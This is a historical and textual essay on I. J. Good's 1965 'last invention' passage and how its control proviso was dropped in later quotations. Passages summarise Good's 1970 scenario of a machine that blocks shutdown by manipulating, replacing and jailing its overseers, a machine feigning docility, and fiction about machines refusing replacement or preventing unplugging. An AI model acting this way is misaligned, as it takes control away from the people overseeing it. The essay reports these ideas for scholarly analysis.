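# How I. J. Good's "last invention" passage was cut and quoted, 1965 to 2026

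## Good, his 1965 paper and the passage everyone quotes

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 58-page paper on how engineers might build a machine far more intelligent than any human being. Most of the paper concerns the brain, but a five-sentence paragraph near the start, called "the passage" in this report, is about what such a machine would do. Good argues that it could design better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would then not need to invent anything else. His one condition, called "the proviso" here, is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have quoted the passage for decades, and many of them change Good's claim by stopping just before the proviso.

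Good (1916–2009) grew up in London as Isidore Jacob Gudak, the son of a Jewish watchmaker from Russian Poland, and finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. In May of that year he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and worked on German naval ciphers with Alan Turing. According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good* (2009), Turing stopped speaking to him after he took a nap on the floor during his first night shift, and relented when Good found a statistical way to speed up the attack on Enigma traffic. Good later moved to the team that used Colossus, an early electronic computer, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* credits him with more than half the theory behind its use. After the war he lectured at Manchester, where he contributed to one of the first stored-program computers, and then spent eleven years at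 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When he wrote about ultraintelligent machines, he had roughly twenty years' experience with computers.

Statisticians know Good as a Bayesian, someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. D. R. Cox (2013), in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry *Good, Irving John*, describes this work as respected but too far from the mainstream of its time for others to absorb easily. When the paper appeared, Good was a senior research fellow at Trinity College, Oxford, and had a post at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. He gave both as his address, but he had written most of the paper earlier. According to a note under the title, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. From 1962 to 1964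 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body, and in the paper he thanks a typist there. In 1967 he left Oxford for Virginia Tech, where he stayed for the rest of his life. Stanley Kubrick consulted him on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### A chapter about brains and meaning

The paper is a chapter in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a book for computer specialists that Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff edited for Academic Press. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it at pages 31 to 88, under *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965). It comes between a survey of information retrieval and a chapter on digital training devices, and the other chapters cover number systems, space probes and the processing of data from particle detectors. The publisher's page for *Advances in Computers* (1966) singles out two subjects close to human thinking,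 information retrieval and "ultraintelligent machines". It also dates the volume to 1 January 1966, one of several competing dates for the paper.

Good divided the text into ten numbered sections. The passage opens Section 2, where he spends about four pages asking what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. It takes up about 730 of the text's roughly 155,500 characters, or half of one percent. The section on recall and information retrieval is about eleven pages long, and the one on cell assemblies about twenty. A cell assembly, in the theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, is a group of neurons that fire together and so embody a thought. Good modified the theory by giving more weight to smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. Other sections deal with communication, the meaning of words and the economy of storing meanings instead of sentences.

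Good's working titles had the same emphasis. Ptak (2011) reproduces a bibliography that Howard Campaigne, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, compiled in about 1964. It lists an item by Good from May 1963 whose title begins with "The Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning" and mentions the construction of an ultraintelligent machine only in the second half. This was probably the first draft, since Good dated that draft to April. The published version of his January 1963 talk has a similar title, "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". At that stage, Good seems to have used the machine as a reason to present a theory of memory, though later readers have mostly been interested in the machine.

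### The six parts of the passage

The passage breaks into six parts, and quoters tend to cut along the joints.

1. The definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity too, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
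3. Three references in brackets.
4. The "last invention" claim. The first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".
5. The proviso. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
6. Two sentences on science fiction. Good finds it curious that people so rarely make the point anywhere else, and adds that science fiction sometimes deserves serious attention.

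Good put the "last invention" claim and the proviso in one thirty-word sentence, with a comma between them. The proviso is the slightly longer part, at sixteen words.

The passage's logic doesn't depend on the bracketed references, but they record some of the idea's history. All three cite Good's own earlier work: a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree; a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*; and an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that he edited. The lecture dates from about the time when IBM hired him for a few weeks to advise on information retrieval and evaluate the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good normally cited himself, and he wrote 29 of the 112 items in the paper's reference list. But he attached these three references to the sentence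 about the explosion, so he evidently thought that he had been making this argument, or something close to it, since 1951. Readers who see the passage without the references have no reason to suspect that the idea is older than the paper.

### How the argument runs

Four of the parts make up an argument, and its structure is easier to see with the proviso moved ahead of the claim that depends on it:

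- Premise (part 1): an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
- Premise (part 2): designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- Conclusion (part 2): an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, and the result would be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.
- Condition (part 5): the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.
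- Conclusion (part 4): people then need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine.

The explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself, not merely something better than a human could design. The word "first" helps explain why it should be able to. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, so it ought to be able to improve on their best design, which is itself. The improved machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

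This is a neat argument, but it needs more than the two premises. The definition compares the machine with "any man", but a large team would presumably build the first one, and a machine that beats every member of a team might not beat the team working together. "Far surpass" may be meant to cover the difference. There must also be room to improve on the first machine, and the improvements must not shrink so quickly from one generation to the next that the process stops. Good also moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, which assumes that somebody or something sets it to work on designing machines. He takes up one version of this last problem in the next paragraph of the paper. In the passage itself he relies on the word "unquestionably" for all these assumptions, and it is a strong word for a statistician whose subject was degrees of belief.

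Still, Good is sure only about what would follow if someone built the machine. He does not say in the passage that anyone will, or when. His forecast comes in the paper's conclusions, some 45 pages later.

### What "need" and "provided that" do

Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people need make, and the word "need" is easy to skip. It means that further human invention is unnecessary after the machine, as long division is for someone with a calculator. People could go on inventing for pleasure or out of pride, and the claim would still be true. "Will make" would be a prediction about their behaviour, and "can make" would suggest that something has disabled or killed them.

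The other readings are easy to reach, however. The website io9 ran an excerpt from a book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat under the headline *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Without the word "need", the line sounds like a threat, while Good's own phrase, taken alone, sounds more like a promise.

Without its proviso, the "last invention" claim does not follow from the first two parts of the passage. Suppose everything in those parts is true: the machines exist, they design better machines, and human intelligence is far behind. It follows only that machines are now the better inventors. Whether people still *need* to invent depends on whether the machines' inventions serve people. If the machines pursue something else, people may badly need new inventions, first of all for dealing with the machines.

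Strictly, Good does not say in this passage what happens if the proviso fails. He only withholds the assurance that people could then stop inventing. In ordinary English, "provided that" also suggests "only if", so most readers will take him to mean that an uncontrolled machine would not be the last invention people need. That reading is reasonable, but it still does not make the passage a prediction of disaster.

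The wording of the proviso is also odd. Good requires that the machine be docile enough to tell its builders how to control it, rather than that they know how themselves. Barrat infers that Good did not believe people would know how to do it themselves. This goes a little beyond the text, since Good does not rule out that they might work it out unaided, but it is the natural inference, because there would be no reason to require instructions from the machine if people already had them. The proviso is also circular. A machine that willingly explains how to control it is already under a fair amount of control, so somebody has to make it docile before it will explain. Good does not say in the passage how they would do so.

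Most readers probably take the two sentences on science fiction for a flourish. In them, Good remarks that "this point" is seldom made outside science fiction. He could mean the explosion, the end of the need to invent, or the whole preceding sentence, including the question of control. The paper soon returns to clever people who overlook the explosion, which favours the first reading. Grammatically, though, the nearest candidate is the sentence that contains the proviso. If a quoter cuts the proviso but keeps the remark about science fiction, the reader can't see that "this point" may include control.

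### "Intelligence explosion" and "singularity"

Good put "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks and explained it only through the sentence it appears in. It means the runaway improvement that follows when ultraintelligent machines design better machines. Good doesn't say in the passage how fast this would happen or whether it would have an upper limit, though the word "explosion" suggests something sudden.

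Many later writers quote the passage as a statement of the "singularity", a break in human history brought on by technology. The passage does not use that word. It describes an intelligence explosion, which might cause such a break, but someone could expect the break from another cause, or expect the explosion and think that history would carry on recognisably through it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before him, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later tied the word to the accelerating pace of technology in general.

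Barrat counts Good's passage as the first of three well-developed definitions of the singularity, but adds that Good never used the term. That may well be right for the technological sense. Good did use the term in its mathematical sense. The IEEE Computer Society lists a 1974 book by D. B. Osteyee and Good whose title includes "the Singularity between Probability Measures". There it describes two probability distributions so different that a single observation is enough to tell which of them produced it.

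### Comparing the quotations

With the parts numbered, we can record exactly which ones a quotation keeps and which it leaves out. We also record whether the quoter shows the omission. A cut is marked if an ellipsis or some other sign shows that words are missing, and silent if not. The silent cuts that matter most here put a full stop where Good had a comma.

Barrat's excerpt contains both a marked cut and a silent one. He prints the definition, the explosion and the "last invention" claim, and marks the cut after "make" with three dots. He also omits the bracketed references from the middle without marking it. Few readers would object to that, since authors routinely remove reference numbers that mean nothing outside the original. A writer who ends the quotation before the sentences on science fiction doesn't need an ellipsis either, because the end of a sentence is a fair place to stop.

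The quotation site organism.earth reproduces the same three parts as Barrat, but ends with a full stop after "make" instead of an ellipsis. Without the ellipsis, readers can't tell that the sentence continues, and they see a complete, unconditional sentence that Good did not write. This need not be bad faith. Many publishers let a quotation end with a full stop wherever the quoted words make a grammatical sentence, as Good's do. A writer may also copy the shortened text from somewhere else and have no sign that anything is missing.

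How a writer uses the quotation matters as much as its length. A writer who only wants to define an ultraintelligent machine can stop after the first sentence and lose nothing. One who wants to credit Good with the idea of an explosion needs to quote the first two parts, and arguably the references. But a writer who quotes the "last invention" claim to tell readers what will become of human beings needs the proviso, because this is the one statement Good made conditional. The surrounding text also matters. Barrat shortens the quotation, but a little further on he complains that writers almost always leave the proviso out, and then prints Good's last-invention sentence in full.

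## What the paper says around the passage

Good begins the paper with a stronger claim than any in the passage: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the passage he says what such a machine would do if somebody built it, not that people need it to survive.

Good gives no reason for his opening sentence when he makes the claim, and the next sentence is about the brain. He comes closest to an argument in Section 2, a little after the passage, where he writes that the machine will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men". These remarks don't fully support the opening sentence, because a machine could improve people's chances of survival without being necessary for it, and neither remark explains why they have to build it early.

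In the book excerpt on Gizmodo, Barrat gives the arms race, pollution and war as reasons from the period. These are plausible, since the paper began as a talk in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, but Good mentions none of them in his introduction. Barrat also observes that writers almost always leave out the opening sentence. Virginia Tech's online record of a 2005 reprint includes it, because the record uses the start of Good's introduction as the abstract.

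### Why the brain comes first

Good argues that people need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. He expects the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he offers the subassembly theory as a way to "take more of the magic out of the brain". The theory has to cover only that first machine, because ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The word "first" in his title therefore limits people's task to one design problem, for which they already have a working example in the human brain.

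Good adds, "But probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." A deus ex machina is the god ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to rescue the characters, so the joke suits an introduction that opens with the survival of man.

Good openly admits that he can demonstrate little of this. He makes "no apology" for speculating, because the early stages of any project need the most speculation, and he promises no blueprint. He writes that the machine will not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". Readers who know only the passage, with its "unquestionably", would think him more confident than he is here.

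### The machine that refuses

The passage ends with the remark that science fiction sometimes deserves serious attention. In the next line, Good recalls a story, without naming it or its writer, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that this difficulty could be overcome, "even if machines can be egotistical", because the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition.

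This exchange bears on a gap in the passage, where Good moves from what a machine could design to what would happen. A machine able to design its successor might not want to. Good replies that the explosion could also happen if one machine kept upgrading itself, without building a rival. A selfish machine would have a motive to do that, so the reply answers the refusal in the story. It doesn't cover a machine with no interest in either kind of improvement, or one whose owners forbid it.

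The question of a machine's motives is also oddly placed, one paragraph after the proviso. Good treats the egotistical machine only as a possible obstacle to the explosion. He doesn't ask whether a machine that refuses orders to protect its own position, and then grows beyond recognition, would be docile enough to tell anyone how to control it.

### Bowden's objection and the "double the cost" step

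The next objection came from B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early popular book on computers. He said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to produce human brains "by the usual method". Good had heard a speaker make a similar point at the engineering meetings where he gave a talk in January 1963. He took these remarks to show that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

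Good agrees that building a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". Bowden's comparison would then fail, because nobody can produce an ultraintelligent mind by the usual method at any price.

The argument in the passage starts from a machine that is already ultraintelligent. Good's "double the cost" step is a separate engineering claim about how to reach that point, and it could be false even if everything in the passage were true. If going from an ordinary mind to one that far surpasses every human being took a thousand times the money, the explosion would still follow once somebody had paid, but Bowden would have had a fair point about whether to begin.

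Good doesn't say where the factor of two comes from. It looks like a round number for "not much more". He does give some support for a small factor elsewhere in the paper, though he never connects it to this step:

- He considers a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything that comes later in its intellectual development. If so, he writes, most of the struggle will be to construct "a machine with the intelligence of an ape". The stretch from ape to human, and presumably beyond, would then be comparatively cheap.
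- A machine would have advantages that no brain has. Good expects computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. The machine could also keep a complete record of its experiences on film, and it could call on a large conventional computer and an information-retrieval system that "would add little to the total cost".
- He suggests that money can replace ingenuity. A well-designed machine of a thousand million components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and a much more carelessly designed one of ten million million might do equally well.

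The first two points make a small factor believable. The third makes it less believable, because the same result could need ten thousand times as many parts, depending on the quality of the design. With that much uncertainty about the hardware, "double" can only be a guess, and "fairly probable" is a reasonable way to describe it.

### What the machine is worth, in keyneses

Since an ultraintelligent machine will be very expensive, Good asks what it would be worth. He compares it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world C. F. Carter had estimated at £100,000 million or more. Good says the machine is worth far more than that, "although the sign is uncertain". Because it will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thinks it might not be extravagant to value it at a megakeynes, or a million times Carter's figure. But he doubts that anyone would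 put up more than about a millikeynes, a thousandth of Carter's figure, to pay for it.

| Amount | In pounds | Good's use for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millikeynes | 100 million | the most that funders are likely to provide |
| 1 keynes | 100,000 million | the value of Keynes to the world, at least |
| 1 megakeynes | 100,000 million million | the value of an ultraintelligent machine |

The break-even chance of success follows by division. If *p* is the chance that the money produces a machine, the project pays for itself on average when *p* times a megakeynes equals a millikeynes:

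*p* × 10⁶ = 10⁻³, so *p* = 10⁻⁹.

The break-even chance is one in a thousand million. Good gives his own figure for the chance that would justify the expense, but the 1999 web transcription of the paper prints it as "108", followed by the transcriber's reminder to check the superscript. A chance can't be larger than one, so the figure can't be 10⁸. It is most likely 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, though only the printed page can confirm this. That would be ten times the break-even chance and would return an average of ten pounds for every pound spent.

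The exact exponent matters little, because the conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot. If the machine were worth only one keynes, the value of a single great economist, the break-even chance would rise to one in a thousand, and a research project with those odds might still find a backer.

The uncertain sign of the machine's value matters far more, and Good leaves it out of his calculation. Suppose that a successful project yields a machine worth plus one megakeynes with probability *q*, and minus one megakeynes otherwise. Success is then worth 2*q* − 1 megakeynes on average, and the break-even chance of success becomes 10⁻⁹ / (2*q* − 1). If *q* is 75 percent, the break-even chance only doubles. If *q* is 55 percent, it rises tenfold, to one in a hundred million. At 50 percent, the machine is worth nothing on average, and no chance of success can justify the expense. Below that,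 a higher chance of success makes the project a worse bet, and people ought to pay to prevent it. Good's case for spending the money therefore depends on a good outcome being more likely than a bad one of the same size, and hardly at all on the probability he calculated.

Good writes that with "say a hundred billion dollars" it might be possible to simulate all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That sum would buy ten thousand million neurons, twice his estimate for the cerebral cortex. The millikeynes he thought obtainable was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, enough for 28 million neurons, or less than a third of one percent of that number. It could have funded only an attempt at a cheaper design, with little chance of success. He jokes that even this much might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

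### The risks Good names

Good raises the risks in the same paragraph as the megakeynes. Straight after he puts a price on the machine, he mentions "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He doesn't say whether he means that people will have no work or that the world will have no use for them. The word "opposite" suggests the second meaning because it follows a sentence on indefinite survival, but "redundant" is also the ordinary British word for someone whose job has gone.

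He then asks if machines might suffer pain, a question he considers more pressing for those with chemical neurons, and if the owners of an ultraintelligent machine ought to dismantle it once it is obsolete. He cites the philosopher Michael Scriven and his own 1962 essay on whether an android could feel pain. He returns to pain some thirty pages later, when he discusses which part of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that if it is an evolutionarily old part, then lower animals are probably conscious too and can feel "real metaphysical pain". He says some experimenters dislike this inference "for obvious reasons".

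The question about obsolete machines follows from the intelligence explosion. If each machine designs a better one, every machine but the latest is out of date, and a society that scraps its old models would be scrapping minds superior to any human's. The machine in the science-fiction story therefore had good reason to refuse to design its replacement.

Good expects the machines to create social problems too, though they might also be able to solve them. He thinks people will fear, respect and perhaps even love the machines. He knows some readers will find this fanciful, but to him these matters seem "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

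That last phrase echoes the end of the passage, where Good finds it curious that people so seldom make "this point" outside science fiction. The echo gives some support to the broader reading of "this point", which includes the question of control as well as the explosion. At least it shows that Good wanted more than a technical prediction to be taken seriously outside science fiction.

Good discusses the risks in only a few sentences and doesn't include a machine that turns on people. He comes closest with the proviso and the uncertain sign, but he doesn't develop either.

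### The neural-net route

Until someone builds the machine, Good expects the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership, with computers supplying speed and accuracy and people supplying imagination. He thinks that by about 1980 the results will encourage large grants for further development.

Good assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine will be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, because the brain works this way. He says the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. As a concrete example, he pictures an artificial neural net, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters and receivers in place of wires. Two units would be more strongly connected if their tuning was closer.

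A teacher would train the net much as one trains a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. A connection has a small chance of moving up one step in strength each time it contributes to a successful result, and a small chance of moving down if it goes unused for long enough. Good wants the machine to be something of a robot, with sight, touch and limbs, because concrete activity makes teaching easier.

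The subassembly theory is his account of how such a net could think. A cell assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second and embodies one conscious thought. When it becomes fatigued and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies and sensory input together determine which assembly fires next.

Good's example is a person reciting the digits of pi. If each digit has one assembly, the current digit can't determine the next, since any digit can follow a 6. But the remnants of the assemblies for the last six digits can. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is followed by 5. If no run of six digits recurs in the stretch to be learned, the last six digits always determine the next one.

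Good compares recall in general to a library search in which several index terms together pick out a document. Each clue adds evidence for one memory over another, and he uses Bayes' theorem to describe how the evidence adds up. He says the brain must examine many memories at once because neurons are too slow to go through them one by one.

On this theory, a statement's meaning consists of the subassemblies it leaves behind, and so of its influence on later thoughts. Linking meanings instead of wordings also saves space. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to associate two ideas by their wordings, but only one to associate them by their meanings. Good expects an ultraintelligent machine to need to save space in the same way.

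### The forecast sentence

Good returns to the machine's consequences at the start of his Conclusions. He warns that what follows is mostly his own opinion, because nobody writing about ultraintelligent machines at that date could offer much else. He thinks it "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," someone will build an ultraintelligent machine. He also thinks it will be "the last invention that man need make", because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. He says this will transform society "in an unimaginable way".

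Good drops the proviso in the forecast sentence. In the passage, 45 pages earlier, he wrote that the machine is the last necessary invention *provided that* it is docile enough. In the forecast sentence he writes that it is the last necessary invention *since* there will be an explosion, a reason he had not treated as sufficient in the passage. Anyone who wants to quote him for an unconditional "last invention" claim can do so accurately from this page.

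The change can be read charitably. "More probable than not" covers both halves of the forecast, the building of the machine and the end of the need to invent. If the second half requires a docile machine, then Good is saying that the chance of a machine that is both built by 2000 and docile is more than one half, and the probability would already account for the proviso. But this reading makes him more optimistic about the building. If he gave docility an 80 percent chance, say, he would have to put the chance of a machine by 2000 above 62.5 percent.

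But nothing in the wording suggests that he did this sum. It seems more likely that he was shortening a claim he had already made in full, so that it could open a summary that otherwise deals with neural nets and memory. If so, he made the same cut as the people who later quoted him, and probably for a similar reason, since the sentence is punchier without the condition.

The predicted date has held up less well than the rest, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. The passage doesn't include the date, so people who quote only the passage don't repeat the error.

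### What Good had said in 1951, 1959 and 1962

Quoters usually drop three references from the middle of the passage, which point to earlier statements by Good. The 1951 review of Hartree's book takes up one page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, so whatever Good said there about machines that design machines must have been brief. The seven-page essay on social implications appeared in an anthology published in London in 1962, though Good lists the 1963 New York edition. IBM issued the 1959 lecture as a research report.

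The 1959 report already contains most of the argument. Good writes that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology and that people will no longer have to work. The outcome could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. Good writes, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

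The 1959 wording plainly resembles the 1965 passage. Both have quotation marks around "explosion" and an adverb that rules out doubt, "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1965. The 1965 version starts better, because Good defines the machine and derives its ability to design machines from the definition, while in 1959 he says only that it must be "good enough". But the 1959 version avoids one of the gaps in the later passage, where Good moves from what the machine could do to what it does without explanation. In 1959 he has people put the machine to work on its successor.

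In the 1959 version people are also freed from work in general, rather than just from the need to invent, which is the narrower and more memorable claim Good makes in 1965. He names extermination outright in 1959, but does not mention it in the 1965 passage or in the paragraph on risks. A reader of the 1965 paper has to infer it from a possible minus sign and the word "redundant".

The safeguard is also different in 1959, when Good advises the builders to give the machines the right aim. This avoids the circularity of the 1965 proviso because the builders supply the aim first. It is no easier to carry out, and Good doesn't say how they would do it. The two safeguards would also produce different machines. A machine given the aim of serving people might do so without taking orders, while a docile one might serve whoever controls it.

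Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the 1959 lines in a timeline and refers readers to Good's publications of 1962, 1965 and 1970. In his 1965 paper, Good quotes the 1959 report at some length, but on another subject. He uses its analogy between the brain and a set of punched cards to argue that a brain works most economically when a reasonable share of it is active at any one time.

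## From the first readers to Vinge's joined quotation, 1965 to 1993

Quotations of Good's paper from before the web are hard to trace. The clearest early one is in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in the December 1968 issue of Playboy. Clarke introduces "Dr. Irving John Good, of Trinity College, Oxford" (Good had left for Virginia the year before) and quotes him: "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make."

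Clarke ends the sentence there with a full stop and gives no sign that a proviso followed. If he was quoting the passage, people began dropping the proviso within about three years of the paper's publication.

But Clarke may not have been quoting the passage. Good wrote "need ever make" there, and Clarke's version has no "ever". Good's forecast sentence has no "ever" either, but it begins differently, so Clarke's version starts like the passage and ends like the forecast. He could have blended the two from memory, or he could have used another text. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) mentions that Good published an article called "Logic of Man and Machine" in New Scientist in 1965. Clarke also quotes Good as saying that to build such a machine is to be "playing with fire", and that fire once "helped keep the other animals at bay". Good's paragraph on risks in the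 1965 paper has nothing like this, which makes a second source more likely. If there was one, Good may have left out the proviso there himself, as he did in the forecast sentence.

### What Clarke made of Good

Clarke also paraphrases the paper's opening sentence, writing that the survival of civilisation "may depend" on building such machines. Good had written that the survival of man "depends" on building one early, so Clarke's version is weaker and less urgent. Clarke adds that machines more intelligent than people could answer all their questions and solve all their problems, a reason Good had not attached to the claim.

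Clarke puts the explosion before the ultraintelligent machine, whereas Good's passage starts with that machine and derives the explosion from it. Clarke expects machines to start improving themselves rapidly once they are intelligent at all. After a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long, a "mental explosion" turns the merely intelligent machine into an ultraintelligent one. This version needs an extra assumption, that a machine of ordinary intelligence can already improve its own design. It would also make Good's "double the cost" step unnecessary, because the machines would do that part of the engineering themselves.

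Clarke called "need" "the operative word here", but he used it to discuss the need that has driven most people throughout history, not to explain Good's claim about inventions. He suggested that the machine's greatest virtue may be to force people to think about the purpose of their existence once they are free of that need. For that to happen, the machines have to work for people, or at least leave them in comfort, which is roughly what Good's proviso was meant to secure.

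Clarke recognized that people might lose control of machines. He answered the fire remark by saying that "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them". Near the end he retold Fredric Brown's story about a computer that, asked whether there is a God, makes sure people can no longer cut its power before answering, "Now there is." Still, he sketched a peaceful future in which a small human population lives alongside a culture of machines with "no areas of conflict". He compared the humans to the Amish, who prosper inside a larger society without adopting its ways. That comparison depends on the larger society's tolerance, and Clarke gave no reason to expect machines to be tolerant.

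The essay also reached readers in book form. Fehlinger (2001), in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, a post to a mailing list, recalls reading it in a magazine in about 1968 and finding it again in Clarke's collection *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*

In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote about what he called "the ignorance explosion", used Good's opening sentence. He wrote that man's survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or else the machine may take over and "render the human race redundant" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The first half is Good's sentence with "depends" softened to "may depend", the same change Clarke made. "Redundant" is also Good's word, from the paragraph on risks, so Lukasiewicz had probably read more of the paper than the passage. He put the hope and the danger into one sentence, while Good had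 kept them several pages apart.

### Good's own returns in 1970 and 1982

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), an article for the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and referred to his published argument that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades. This time, he gave the machine's "promise and dangers" equal weight in the abstract and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

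In the extract that Muehlhauser prints, Good no longer based his case on a forecast. He argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon would justify thinking about it, because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad". (Muehlhauser supplied "soon", in square brackets, in place of Good's wording.) Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, the same year by which he had predicted in his 1965 paper that computers would start attracting large grants.

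Good then considered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. He thought the machine could get round this in stages:

1. It recommends who should operate it, and recommends paying them well. It picks older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces these operators with robots, so that nobody can turn off the power.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".
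4. If ridicule fails, it has them imprisoned or executed.

In the first stage, the machine gives advice that sounds sensible and people take it, without any force or disobedience on the machine's part. This exposes a problem with the 1965 proviso, which has people gain control by listening to the machine, since that is how they lose it in the 1970 scenario. A machine that only pretended to be docile would also explain how to control it, but its explanation would be worthless. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. This is closer to his 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings than to the proviso.

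In 1970 he also wrote that if the machines took over and people became "redundant and ultimately extinct", a complex society of machines might carry on with nobody there to be interested in it. In the 1965 paper, "redundant" could simply mean out of work. In 1970 he made redundancy a stage on the way to extinction, which suggests that he had meant something graver in 1965, though he may only have come to think so later.

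If machines cannot be conscious, Good continued, the result would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He preferred this to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, because he gave such societies a utility below zero. The ranking follows from his assumptions, but it compares the zombie world only with those societies. A zombie world would still be an enormous loss compared with the long human survival he had valued at a megakeynes in 1965.

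In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help. He observed that philosophers had worked on their problems for 2,500 years without coming near a solution, and wondered whether people had to solve these problems before they could design an ethical machine. He wrote that building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it "cannot be ruled out". This has the same circularity as the proviso, because people would have to build the machine before they had its answers about ethics, but could trust those answers only if its ethics were already good enough. His wording here is much more modest than the "unquestionably" of 1965.

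### How Vinge joined two places in the paper

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To show that others had anticipated this, he quoted von Neumann from the 1950s and Good from the 1960s.

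Vinge joined the passage and the forecast sentence, which are some 45 pages apart, into a quotation from Good that looks like one paragraph with a small gap.

| Good's text | Where Good put it | What Vinge did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | Section 2 | kept it, with "any" typed twice in "any any man" |
| The explosion | Section 2 | kept it |
| Three references to Good's earlier work | Section 2 | cut them silently |
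| The "last invention" claim | Section 2 | kept it, with emphasis on "last" |
| The proviso | Section 2 | kept it |
| Two sentences on science fiction | Section 2 | replaced them with three dots |
| The rest of the paper up to the Conclusions | about 45 pages | covered it with the same three dots |
| The forecast that the machine will probably come before 2000 and be the last invention needed | Conclusions | kept it |
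| The reason, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'" | Conclusions | cut it silently, with a full stop for Good's comma |
| The remark that this will transform society "in an unimaginable way" | Conclusions | stopped before it |

The three dots follow the ordinary rules of quotation, since they mark an omission. But most readers would guess that only a sentence or two was missing, and would suppose that Good went more or less straight from the proviso to the forecast. The quotation also omits the references and the reason for the forecast, without marking either cut.

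Vinge's joining of the two passages changes how the forecast reads. In the printed paper, a reader who reaches the Conclusions may well have forgotten the proviso, and so read the second "last invention" claim as unconditional. In Vinge's version, the proviso is in the sentence immediately before the claim, and the wording supports two readings. Some readers will apply the proviso to the claim and take Good to mean that the machine will be the last necessary invention if it is docile. Others will think that Good raised the question of control and then set it aside because he considered a docile machine more likely than not.

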